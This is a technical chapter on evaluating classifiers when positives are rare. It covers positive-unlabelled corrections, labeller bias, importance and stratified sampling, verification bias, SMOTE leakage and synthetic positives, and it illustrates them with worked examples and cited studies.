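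Suppose a specialist clinic has 10,000 patients who have not been tested for a disease, and 50 of them have it. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and a 0.2% false-positive rate flags 40 of the 50 and about 20 others. An evaluator who treats every untested patient as a negative counts all 60 or so flagged patients as false alarms and measures a false-positive rate of 0.6%, three times the true rate. Measured precision among these patients is zero, although two-thirds of those flagged have the disease.

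Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derived formulas for correcting such errors. Let b be the share of positives among the unchecked cases, s the sensitivity and f the true false-positive rate. The share of unchecked cases that the classifier flags, g, includes both kinds of case:

g = sb + f(1 − b)

Rearranging gives the true false-positive rate and the precision:

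f = (g − sb) / (1 − b)

precision = sb / g

At the clinic, g is 0.6%, s is 80% and b is 0.5%. The formulas give the correct false-positive rate of 0.2% and precision of 67%. But these results depend heavily on b, which the evaluator may have to guess. If she thinks that only 25 patients have the disease, she will calculate a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a precision of 33%. If she thinks that 100 have it, the false-positive rate will come out negative, which is impossible, so she can at least tell that one of her inputs is wrong.

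The effect on the AUROC is usually smaller. A random unchecked case is itself a positive with probability b, and a known positive then ranks above it half the time on average. Otherwise the unchecked case is a real negative, and the known positive ranks above it with probability equal to the true AUROC. The measured AUROC is therefore b/2 + (1 − b) × the true AUROC. If the true AUROC is 0.9, hidden positives making up 10% of the unchecked cases would lower the measured figure to 0.86, while 1 in 10,000 would lower it by only 0.00004.

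Hidden positives do not change the sensitivity measured on a fixed set of known positives. But measured sensitivity can be too high if an evaluator looks for positives only among the cases the classifier flagged. If the classifier flags 40 of 100 positives and she confirms all 40, the other 60 are still assumed to be negatives, so she measures a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 40%. To find the missed positives, she has to check some unflagged cases, as the next section describes.

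### Evaluation without confirmed negatives

Researchers call learning from known positives and unchecked cases *positive-unlabelled learning*. If the known positives are a random sample of all positives, a model trained to tell them from unchecked cases will, in theory, rank cases in the same order as one trained on correct labels. For example, if investigators have identified 7% of couriers, a phone with a 50% chance of belonging to a courier has a 3.5% chance of belonging to a known one. Every probability shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The NSA's decision to train on assumed negatives was therefore reasonable, but its seven positives were far too few to learn that order reliably.

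The table lists what an evaluator can recover if the known positives are a random sample of all positives.

| Measure | Effect of counting unchecked cases as negatives | Further information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on known positives | None | None |
| False-positive rate | Too high if the classifier is better than guessing | Share of positives among unchecked cases |
| Precision | Too low | Share of positives among unchecked cases |
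| AUROC | Slightly too low if positives are rare | Share of positives among unchecked cases |
| Which of two classifiers has the higher AUROC | None on average | None |

The last row comes from *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which proves that the classifier with the higher expected AUROC against unchecked cases also has the higher true AUROC. A builder can therefore choose between classifiers without knowing the base rate. The result concerns expected values, so with only seven positives the worse classifier could easily score higher by chance.

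Their other measure, proxy accuracy, does require the base rate. It is the share of the population that the classifier leaves unflagged, plus twice the product of the base rate and the sensitivity. This sum equals the true accuracy plus the base rate, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy. This helps little when the target is very rare, because accuracy favours rules that flag nobody.

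Wang and colleagues also warned about where the unchecked cases come from. If investigators draw one sample and remove the positives they recognise, the remaining cases contain a smaller share of positives than the population. If they recognise half of the positives, that share falls by nearly half. An evaluator who then used the population's base rate in the formulas would overcorrect.

The share of positives can be estimated from the data only under further assumptions. If some negatives look exactly like positives, no one can tell from the data how many of the lookalikes are positives, and an algorithm can find only an upper limit on the share. This is a serious obstacle for a courier detector, because some journalists and aid workers look like couriers.

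Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on twelve public datasets by hiding known positives among the unchecked cases. The corrected AUROCs were generally close to the true values when the team supplied the real share of positives, and on the whole they still beat the uncorrected ones when an algorithm estimated that share. But in a dataset called Bank, where 9.5% of the unchecked cases were positive, the uncorrected AUROC was off by 0.042 on average, while the two corrections based on estimates were off by 0.088 and 0.115. The estimated shares were off by about 24 percentage points on average. An error a thousandth of that size would still be about 24 times a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

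The formulas can also correct for negatives mislabelled as positives. If a quarter of the labelled positives are really negatives, and the classifier flags hardly any negatives, a measured sensitivity of 50% implies a true sensitivity of about 67%. This assumes that the mislabelled cases resemble ordinary negatives. The phones from the NSA's reports would not meet that condition, because the analysts had picked them for their travel. If some belonged to innocent people who travelled like couriers, counting them as positives in the test could have made the detector look better than it was.

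Published evaluations often leave these assumptions unstated. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviewed 51 articles that proposed such classifiers. In 42, researchers started with fully labelled data and hid the labels of some positives in the training set. They could then measure performance exactly on a test set with true labels, but hiding labels at random guarantees that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, which may not be true of real data. Five articles reported the F-measure, which combines precision and sensitivity, using only genuinely unlabelled data, and none mentioned that the figure relied on the labelled positives being selected at random.

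### Labellers miss rare positives

Checking the cases by hand removes the need for these assumptions only if the labellers are accurate. People who search for something rare tend to answer "no" too often. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and researchers have found it in tasks including radiology and airport baggage screening.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous "blast" cells or harmless ones. They first reanalysed a laboratory experiment with students. When 10% of the pictures were of blast cells, individual students missed 51% of the blasts on average.

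Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. Voting reduces errors when each person is usually right but increases them when each person is usually wrong. If seven labellers each independently miss a positive with probability 40%, the majority will miss it 29% of the time, but if that probability is 60%, the majority will miss it 71% of the time.

The team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The platform treated two-thirds of the images as unlabelled, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which the platform revealed after each response and used to rank the competitors. The researchers set the share of blasts among these feedback images at either 20% or 50%. They asked some people for a yes or no and others for a probability, which made four groups of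 67 to 75 people.

With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the harmless cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, although the share of blasts among the unlabelled images had not changed. Asking for probabilities made little difference to individual misses, but it reduced misses when the researchers averaged nine people's answers, because a "probably not" added more to the average than a flat "no".

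The researchers also adjusted the probabilities, using the images with known answers. If p is the original probability, the adjusted probability q satisfies

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + c,

where a and c are the values that best fit the known answers. Adjusting each person's answers separately backfired in the group with 20% blasts in its feedback, raising the individual miss rate to about 60%. Epping and colleagues suggested that one person sees too few known images for a stable correction. A further adjustment to the nine-person averages worked much better, bringing the miss rate down to about 9% with a false-positive rate of about 3%.

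Models learned many of the labellers' mistakes. In the group that gave yes-or-no answers and whose feedback contained 20% blasts, majority labels missed 28% of the blasts. Neural networks trained on the combined answers missed 24% of the blasts in new images.

The team could measure those misses because medical specialists had supplied the true labels. An evaluator who has only the crowd's labels can overestimate a classifier's sensitivity. Suppose there are 60 obvious positives and 40 subtle ones, and the labellers find all the obvious ones but only 12 of the subtle ones. A classifier that catches 90% of the obvious positives and 30% of the subtle ones has a true sensitivity of 66%, but its expected sensitivity on the 72 positives that the labellers found is 80%. It also flags about eight of the 28 positives that the labellers missed, and the evaluator counts those as false alarms.

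The experiment covered one task, and a 20% share of positives is far higher than in a search for couriers, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. The remedies also use up positives. The feedback set contained 116 different blast images, but an investigator with only twenty couriers would have to draw any examples for training labellers from those twenty. Epping and colleagues recommended keeping two separate sets of known cases when positives can be spared. One should have enough positives to keep labellers alert, and the other should match the real base rate to measure their errors.

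## Finding more test positives by targeted labelling

An investigator with only twenty known couriers may be able to find more, because the people she has not checked probably include some. Similarly, any large pool of unlabelled payments, scans or messages probably contains positives that no one has found. If an expert can establish the true class of any case, she must still choose which cases to check, because checking them all would cost too much.

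Labelling a random sample gives unbiased results but uses nearly all the labels on negatives. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) showed in *Needle in a Haystack* that the number of random labels needed to measure sensitivity is inversely proportional to the base rate. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 positives, so at a base rate of 1 in 50,000 the investigator would have to label about 3.1 million people.

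An evaluator can use the detector's own scores to find positives with less labelling. If positives are more common among high-scoring cases, she can check those cases more often and then correct the estimates for the uneven sampling. The method is weakest for low-scoring cases, which are checked less often.

### What the unflagged items can hide

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 items out of a million, and experts check all 1,000 and confirm 300 positives. Its precision is 30%. Its sensitivity is 300 divided by the number of positives in the whole pool, including any among the 999,000 unflagged items. The experts then check a random sample of 1,000 unflagged items and find no positives.

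The detector may have missed many positives even though the experts found none in their sample of unflagged items. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of the unflagged items, or about 3,000, could be positives. Sensitivity could therefore be as low as 300 in 3,300, or 9%. If the experts had found one positive, it would have represented 999 in the pool, and the estimated sensitivity would have been 300 in 1,299, or 23%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 92%.

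A single item can change the estimate from 100% to 23%, and checking more flagged items would not make it steadier. To show that sensitivity is at least 80%, the experts would have to show that the detector missed no more than 75 positives. This would require checking about 40,000 unflagged items and finding no positives among them. A detector that had missed only 20 positives (a sensitivity of 94%) would fail that test more than half the time.

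Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) points out that reporting a sensitivity estimate without a confidence interval rewards people for checking fewer unflagged documents, because a small sample is less likely to include a miss. In simulated legal searches, a common interval based on the normal distribution contained the true sensitivity only 86% of the time instead of the intended 95%. For one real search, the interval ran from 48.5% to 107%, even though sensitivity can't exceed 100%.

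Webber's preferred method uses the samples of flagged and unflagged documents to estimate a plausible range for the number of positives in each group, then calculates a range for sensitivity from those numbers. Its intervals contained the true sensitivity 95% of the time. For the example in which the experts found no missed positives, the method gives an interval of about 11% to 100%. Webber also found that spending about 20% of the labels on flagged documents and 80% on unflagged ones gave close to the narrowest interval for sensitivity, but made the estimate of precision less accurate.

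Some legal teams have used cruder rules. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" on checking 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of positives among unreviewed documents to within 2 percentage points, or about 20,000 items in a pool of a million. Even if none of 2,399 unflagged items were positive, about 1,250 positives could remain in that pool, and sensitivity could be as low as 19%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes another common rule, which is to estimate sensitivity after each batch and stop the first time the estimate passes the target. This favours estimates that are too high by chance, much as reporting the best of twenty classifiers does.

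### Weighting the labels

In *stratified sampling*, the investigator divides the pool into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Here she could separate the near misses, which scored just below the threshold, from the other unflagged items.

| Score band | Items | Checked | Positives found | Items each label represents | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
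| Near misses | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Low scores | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 300 in 390, or 77%. *Importance sampling* follows the same principle but gives each item its own chance of selection, usually based on its score. The investigator weights each label by 1 divided by that chance, so an item with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 items. The estimates are then

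sensitivity = total weight of flagged positives / total weight of all positives

precision = total weight of flagged positives / total weight of all flagged items,

where the totals cover only the items she has labelled.

The usual method calculates an interval from the spread of the weighted results. For the data in the table, it gives 38 to 142 positives among the near misses, which makes sensitivity 68% to 89%. This design used 3,000 labels, while random labelling would need about 160,000 to produce an interval that narrow.

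But the calculation treats the low-scoring band as having no uncertainty, because the experts found no positives there. By the rule of three, that band could contain up to 2,970 positives, so sensitivity could still be as low as about 9%. The narrow interval is valid only if nearly all the missed positives are near misses. To raise the lower limit to about 50% without that assumption, the experts would have to check roughly 19,000 low-scoring items and find no positives.

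Suppose the low-scoring band contains ten positives. A sample of 1,000 will miss all ten about 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it will usually find one, which scales up to an estimated 990 positives in the band and lowers the estimated sensitivity to 22%. The estimated number of positives is right on average, but any one sample gives an estimate that is either slightly too low or far too high.

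### Adapting the sample as labels arrive

Marchant and Rubinstein worked out which sampling probabilities give the least variable estimate in large samples. Applied to sensitivity, their formula makes an item's chance of selection proportional to

(1 − s)√p if the detector flagged it, and s√p if it did not,

where s is the sensitivity and p is the item's probability of being a positive. If sensitivity is 75%, an unflagged item should be three times as likely to be selected as a flagged item with the same p. The square root keeps unlikely positives in the sample, because an item with one-hundredth of the probability is still selected one-tenth as often.

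The investigator knows neither s nor p in advance. Marchant and Rubinstein therefore start from the detector's scores and label items in small batches, using the labels from each batch to update their estimates of p before selecting the next. They store each label with the weight that applied when they selected the item. So that the updates also apply to unlabelled items, they divide the pool into 256 score bands and assume that neighbouring bands have similar shares of positives.

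They tested the method on seven pools of up to 676,267 items, including card payments to be checked for fraud and pairs of product listings that might describe the same product. In the most imbalanced pool, negatives outnumbered positives by 3,381 to 1. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, and repeated each test 1,000 times. After 2,000 labels, their method had the smallest error, or tied for it, on six of the seven pools. On one set of product listings, the mean squared error of random sampling was at least ten times that of the methods that favoured likely positives. Updating helped little when the detector's scores were already accurate, and random sampling was competitive when positives were common.

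In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) focused on validation with fewer labels. Their method also alternates between labelling and updating, starting with ten labels and doubling the batch each time. After each batch, it fits a rising curve that converts scores into probabilities of being positive. They tested it on image classifiers for 1,000 categories, each making up about 0.1% of a large photograph collection. With fewer than 100 labels per category, the typical error in the estimated F1 score was below 0.1. Competing methods needed up to ten times as many labels to match its accuracy.

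One of those competing methods labelled the highest-scoring images. It performed badly in the collection of over a million images because it rarely reached the positives that the classifier had missed. Poms and colleagues' method has a milder version of this weakness, because in round i it samples only from the 3(i + 1)n highest-scoring items, where n is the number the classifier flagged. In the pool of a million with 1,000 flagged items, round five would cover 18,000 items. The team acknowledged that this can undercount missed positives, but found that the lower variance more than made up for it. That trade is reasonable for photographs, where most missed positives still score fairly high. It would be a poor one for couriers who are hiding, since they may score too low to be sampled, and positives outside the sampled range can affect neither the estimate nor its margin of error.

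A safer design reserves some labels for random sampling. If a tenth of the selection is random, no label can count for more than ten times what it would in a purely random sample. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) uses such a mixture to choose a threshold that reaches a required sensitivity with a stated probability. The method remains valid when the scores are inaccurate, but the chosen threshold will then probably let through more false alarms. According to *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), this kind of sampling can raise precision by up to 20 times at a given sensitivity target.

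### Combining strata with weights

Updating after each batch is awkward for a company that sends all its items to labellers at once. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, proposed a simpler design for this case. The company divides the pool into strata, allocates labels to them in proportion to their size, and uses importance sampling within each.

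They measured a classifier's overall error rate rather than its sensitivity. The table shows random sampling's mean squared error divided by each design's. A value of 9 means that random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to do as well.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
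| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Smaller digits dataset | 3.78% | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Proprietary dataset | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary dataset | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

Combining strata with weights usually did better than using either alone. On the breast cancer data, it worked even with a set of scores that had made importance sampling worse than random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro proved that the combination beats strata alone only if the weights reduce the variance within strata on average. It beats weights alone only if removing chance differences between strata helps more than fixing each stratum's share of the labels hurts. Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive method did better still on MNIST, at 10.31.

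Allocating labels by stratum size could seriously hamper a search for rare positives. If the investigator used the three score bands from the earlier example as strata, 99% of her labels would go to the low-scoring band. She would probably do better with strata unrelated to the score, such as regions or time periods. Even the lowest error rate in the table, 0.44%, is about 220 times the base rate of 1 in 50,000.

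### Daily sampling at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses importance sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, described the system. It gives each item a chance of selection proportional to

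views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant lets an item with a very low score still enter the sample. A large language model labels the selected items, and the system divides each item's views by its chance of selection before calculating the share. In three policy areas, using the risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many positives in the sample as selecting by views alone.

The team also ran a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them positive, and 10,000 labels. Using the scores made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. When the team raised the scores to the fourth power, positives rose from 1.9% to 20% of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide. Of two items with equal views, one scoring 0.9 was about 6,600 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.1, instead of nine times. The few low-scoring items that entered the sample therefore had very large weights,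 and the 10,000 labels were only as informative as about 100 equally weighted ones.

Dobi and colleagues track the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa² for weights a, and recommend favouring high scores only as much as needed to find enough positives. In their simulations, scores that had become less accurate did not bias the estimates but widened the interval by up to 63%.

### Errors in the labels

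Weighting corrects for how the investigator selected the items but not for labelling mistakes. A labeller's false positives inflate the measured share of positives. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true share is 0.1%, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The measured share is then 0.19%, nearly double the true share.

The effect on a detector's measured sensitivity can be even larger. Suppose the detector caught all 300 positives in the pool of a million. A labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate would still mark about 999 of the 999,000 unflagged items as positive. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain about one of these errors on average. Scaled up to all the unflagged items, that one error would count as 999 missed positives, and the detector's sensitivity would appear to be 23% instead of 100%.

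Rearranging the formula for the share a classifier flags gives the true share as (measured share − f)/(s − f), where s and f are now the labeller's sensitivity and false-positive rate. This correction requires a very accurate f. If f is actually 0.1% but the evaluator believes it is 0.15%, the corrected share comes out at 0.04%, less than half the true share. Measuring a rate this small takes many checked negatives. It is often easier to have experts recheck every unflagged item that a labeller marks as positive, since there will be few of them. When its estimate jumps, Pinterest similarly sends the positives that most influence the estimate to specialists.

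Rechecking apparent positives does not recover the positives that the labeller missed. Epping and colleagues found that people overlook rare positives, and language models can do so too. In Dobi and colleagues' tests, the sensitivity of individual models ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 8 points above. For some targets, even experts disagree about what counts as a positive. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) suggested that a majority vote of three specialists might find legally relevant documents with only about 75% sensitivity and 75% precision. It dismissed methods that rely on supposedly precise estimates of sensitivity as "pseudo-science".

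Couriers are an extreme case of this problem, because investigators may be unable to tell a courier from an aid worker even after checking. If they cannot, no sampling design will produce a trustworthy estimate.

### When there is little to find

Accurate labels do not help if the pool contains no positives. If an engineer searches ten years of records for a type of failure that has never happened, she can put an upper bound on its rate but cannot measure a detector's sensitivity to it.

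The scores may also be unrelated to the positives the detector missed. Couriers who seldom travel, for example, may be scattered among the low-scoring majority, and sampling by score will then find them more slowly than sampling at random. The investigator then needs other leads, such as informants or a second detector that uses different records. She can raise the sampling probability of anyone those leads point to, as long as she records the probability and gives everyone else some chance of selection.

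### Why the sample is not an ordinary test set

People can easily forget to apply the weights to a dataset collected this way, because it looks like any other labelled dataset. Doctors make a similar mistake when they evaluate a screening test using only patients who had a biopsy, since patients with abnormal results are more likely to have one. Medical statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*.

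Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, gave an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of those had the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy and five of those had the disease. Among the biopsied patients, 50 of the 55 with the disease had abnormal scans, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five missed cases represent 50. Weighting each group by the inverse of its biopsy rate lowers the sensitivity to 57% and the false-positive rate from 42% to 9%.

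The weighted figure can be very unstable when the sample contains few missed cases. With one missed case instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. They also simulated screening 5,000 people and checking the diagnosis in 10% of them, mostly those with high test results. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected values ran from 0.58 to 0.86, about the spread expected from a study of only 100 people in which everyone's diagnosis was checked.

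Unweighted precision is also misleading, as it is on any balanced test set. In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) built test sets for rare visual concepts by taking 20 images from each of ten score bands for every model they compared. About half the images were positives. Such a set can help rank models, though the team acknowledged it might be biased.

F1 scores also depend on the share of positives. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a study of matching company names, a rule that always answered "yes" had an F1 score of 98.6 out of 100 on a group where 97.3% of pairs were positive, and 18.5 on a group where 10.2% were.

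If nobody recorded the sampling probabilities, an evaluator has to estimate the weights by comparing the labelled cases with the rest of the pool, as *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) does for sound recordings. Weighting cannot make up for missing kinds of cases that had no chance of being selected.

### Training on the positives found

Newly found positives are also valuable for training, especially those that the detector missed. But moving them out of the test data can badly distort the sensitivity estimate. In the stratified example, the experts found 300 positives that the detector had flagged and ten that it had missed. If the builder moves those ten into the training data and keeps the 300 for testing, the measured sensitivity rises from 77% to 100% before he retrains the detector.

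He can avoid this by dividing the pool at random before the search begins, as Stretcu and colleagues did. He can then search the training half wherever he expects to find useful examples, without recording any probabilities, but in the test half he has to follow the sampling design and keep every labelled item there. Early on, when the detector is weak, more training positives probably help most. Before deployment, most of the labelling effort should go into the test half, particularly its unflagged items.

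A weighted test sample can be reused to evaluate later versions of the detector if the builder has not trained or tuned them on it. Poms and colleagues used samples chosen for one image classifier to evaluate two others, and the mean squared error was at most double that of a sample chosen for the classifier being evaluated. However, their classifiers were fairly similar. A new detector that works differently may flag many items to which the old one gave low scores. The sample will contain few of these items, and they will have very large weights.

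## Synthetic positives in training and in testing

If a search of the unchecked cases finds too few positives, the builder can make *synthetic positives*, which are examples created for the purpose rather than found in use. They are easy to make, so a set of twenty couriers can grow to twenty thousand. They can help a classifier learn, but a test on them measures only how well the classifier finds the examples the builder made.

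### Four sources

Interpolation creates a positive by blending the features of real ones. Simulation builds a positive from knowledge of the target, as when a programmer turns a textbook list of symptoms into records of imaginary patients. Given a description, a language model can write positives, such as a thousand messages from fictional people in danger. People can also stage an event. An engineer might damage a bearing and record its vibrations, or an agency might send officers with phones along the routes it thinks couriers take. A later section covers staged deception by AI models.

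A staged event is recorded by real sensors and record-keeping systems, so it includes noise that a simulation may leave out. But the person staging it still decides what happens. The officers would behave as the agency imagines couriers behave, so a detector could find all of them and still miss real couriers who behave differently. Simulators and language models have the same weakness because they rely on what people already believe or have written about the target. Interpolation doesn't depend on such beliefs, but the examples it produces will share any gaps in the real positives.

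### Interpolation with SMOTE

The best-known interpolation method is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Nitesh Chawla and colleagues published in 2002. More than 34,000 works cite it, according to Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. To make a synthetic courier, the algorithm takes a real one, finds the five other couriers with the most similar features, and picks one of the five at random. It then draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and moves that fraction of the way from the first courier to the second:

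new courier = first courier + λ × (second courier − first courier)

Suppose the first courier makes 2 trips a month and 10 calls a day, the second makes 6 trips and 30 calls, and λ is 0.25. The new courier makes 3 trips a month and 15 calls a day.

To balance twenty couriers against 2,000 negatives, SMOTE would have to make 1,980 synthetic couriers. They would all lie on at most 100 lines, because SMOTE pairs each of the twenty real couriers with only five others.

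Interpolation can also create synthetic couriers who resemble no real courier. In the earlier example, investigators had identified 12 couriers who travel every week and three who seldom travel. Each of those three has only two others like him, so at least three of his five partners are frequent travellers. Most of the synthetic couriers made from these three would therefore travel a moderate amount, as many innocent people do.

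Researchers have proposed dozens of SMOTE variants, but the evidence for them is weak. Intharah and colleagues reviewed work on tabular data, where each case is a row of features. In papers that proposed a new method, the new method beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrank when researchers used a strong algorithm and tuned its threshold. Intharah and colleagues concluded that nobody has shown the variants to beat the simpler remedies of giving positives more weight in training and moving the threshold.

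Some individual results look better. In *Evaluating the Role of Data Enrichment Approaches towards Rare Event Analysis*, Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2024) studied rare manufacturing failures, such as sheet breaks in a paper mill, and reported that enriching the data raised the F1 score by up to 48%. But this was the largest gain across many combinations of techniques, some of which filled in missing sensor readings instead of making new positives.

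### Why testing is different

Suppose a builder trains a classifier on 1,000 simulated couriers and tests it on twenty real ones. If the simulation is poor, the classifier will probably catch few of the twenty, and he will find out. He does not have to trust the simulator, because he uses it only for training and tests the classifier on real couriers.

Now suppose he trains on the twenty real couriers and tests on the 1,000 simulated ones, and the classifier catches 950. The exact 95% interval for its sensitivity to simulated couriers is about 93% to 96%. This result doesn't measure how much simulated couriers differ from real ones, and simulating another million wouldn't change that.

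Using the same simulator for training and testing makes the problem worse, because the classifier can learn the simulator's artifacts. If simulated phone records never have gaps and real ones do, a classifier can separate simulated couriers from real negatives without learning anything about couriers.

Good synthetic training data would ease the trade-off between training and testing. If simulated couriers were the only positives needed for training, the builder could test the finished classifier on all twenty real ones, which is not possible with cross-validation.

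### Oversampling before splitting

Interpolation can invalidate a test even when the builder means to test on real cases. Applying SMOTE to the whole dataset before splitting it causes the same kind of leak as copying positives before making the folds. Some synthetic positives in the training set will be blends of real positives in the test set, and others will land in the test set while their source cases are in the training set.

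In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed that applying SMOTE before splitting the data can inflate the AUROC. They generated 10,000 cases with five random features and labelled 10% of the cases positive at random, so the features had no real relationship to the labels. When they split the data and then applied SMOTE, the AUROC was 0.48, about what guessing would give. When they applied SMOTE before splitting, it was 0.95.

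Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that the same mistake explained why many studies had reported near-perfect predictions of preterm birth. The studies used a public database of electrical activity in the uterus, recorded during 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in a preterm birth. The team identified eleven studies that appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data, rebuilt their methods, and ran them with oversampling before and after the split. The table covers the six that reported an AUROC for the full set of recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that makes more synthetic positives where the real ones are hard to learn.

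| Algorithm and oversampling method | Published AUROC | Rebuilt, oversampling before split | Rebuilt, oversampling after split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
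| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

In all eleven studies, oversampling after the split gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.62. The team filled in missing details of the original methods as favourably as it could, so small differences in method are unlikely to explain the drop in AUROC.

The leak is large. Balancing 38 preterm births against 262 others takes 224 synthetic positives, so about 85% of the positives in a typical test fold would be synthetic. In ten-fold cross-validation, about 99% of those synthetic positives would have at least one of their two source recordings in the training data.

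Oversampling helped a little when the team applied it correctly. This means splitting the data first and then interpolating only between training positives, starting afresh in each round of cross-validation. It raised the AUROC in all eleven reconstructions, by 0.02 to 0.11, although they all relied on the same 38 positives.

The mistake is common. Intharah and colleagues estimated from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it. Readers can sometimes detect the mistake from the published numbers. If a study tested each of the 38 real positives once and pooled the results, its sensitivity must be a whole number of thirty-eighths, which can round to 95% or 97% but not to 96%. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops numerical checks on reported scores and applies them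 to the preterm-birth studies. The checks allow for scores averaged over folds, and readers can use them without rebuilding a classifier.

### Distorted risk estimates

Dividing the odds by a constant, the correction described earlier for balanced training data, works if the builder changed only the proportions of positives and negatives. SMOTE also changes what the positives look like, so no single constant can undo its effect on predicted probabilities.

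Researchers disagree about how much resampling distorts predicted probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites simulations in which logistic regression strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome after oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that SMOTE did much less harm in random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. Across five datasets, SMOTE raised expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, by only 0.009.

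Discarding negatives at random was far more harmful. In a dataset with 70 negatives for each positive, it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395, so the predictions were off by about 40 percentage points on average. Liu attributed this largely to the training sets becoming too small. Recalibration, which fits a curve that maps the model's scores to observed frequencies, reduced calibration error by up to 66% and barely changed the AUROC.

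These findings are compatible because the two studies concern different kinds of model. Liu's datasets were also much less imbalanced than a search for couriers, and recalibration needs real positives that the builder has not used in training. The distortion matters to a doctor who tells patients their individual risk, but a builder can ignore it if they only rank cases or if they set the threshold using real positives.

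### Simulated patients with rare diseases

Rare genetic diseases suit simulation because doctors have described thousands of them, often from very few patients. SHEPHERD, a program from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, uses a patient's symptoms to rank the genes that might be causing the illness. *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases* describes how the lab trained SHEPHERD on simulated patients and tested it on 465 real ones from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people with hard-to-diagnose conditions. These patients had 299 different diseases, 83% of which occurred in only one patient.

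SHEPHERD identified the correct gene in 40% of the patients and ranked it between third and fourth on average. With 465 patients, the 95% interval for the 40% is roughly 36% to 45%. Cross-validation on these patients could not have tested the diseases that occurred only once. Simulated patients supplied training examples of those diseases, so the real patients could be kept for testing. But the 40% is an average over many diseases, so it does not measure how well SHEPHERD recognises any one of the roughly 250 diseases with a single patient.

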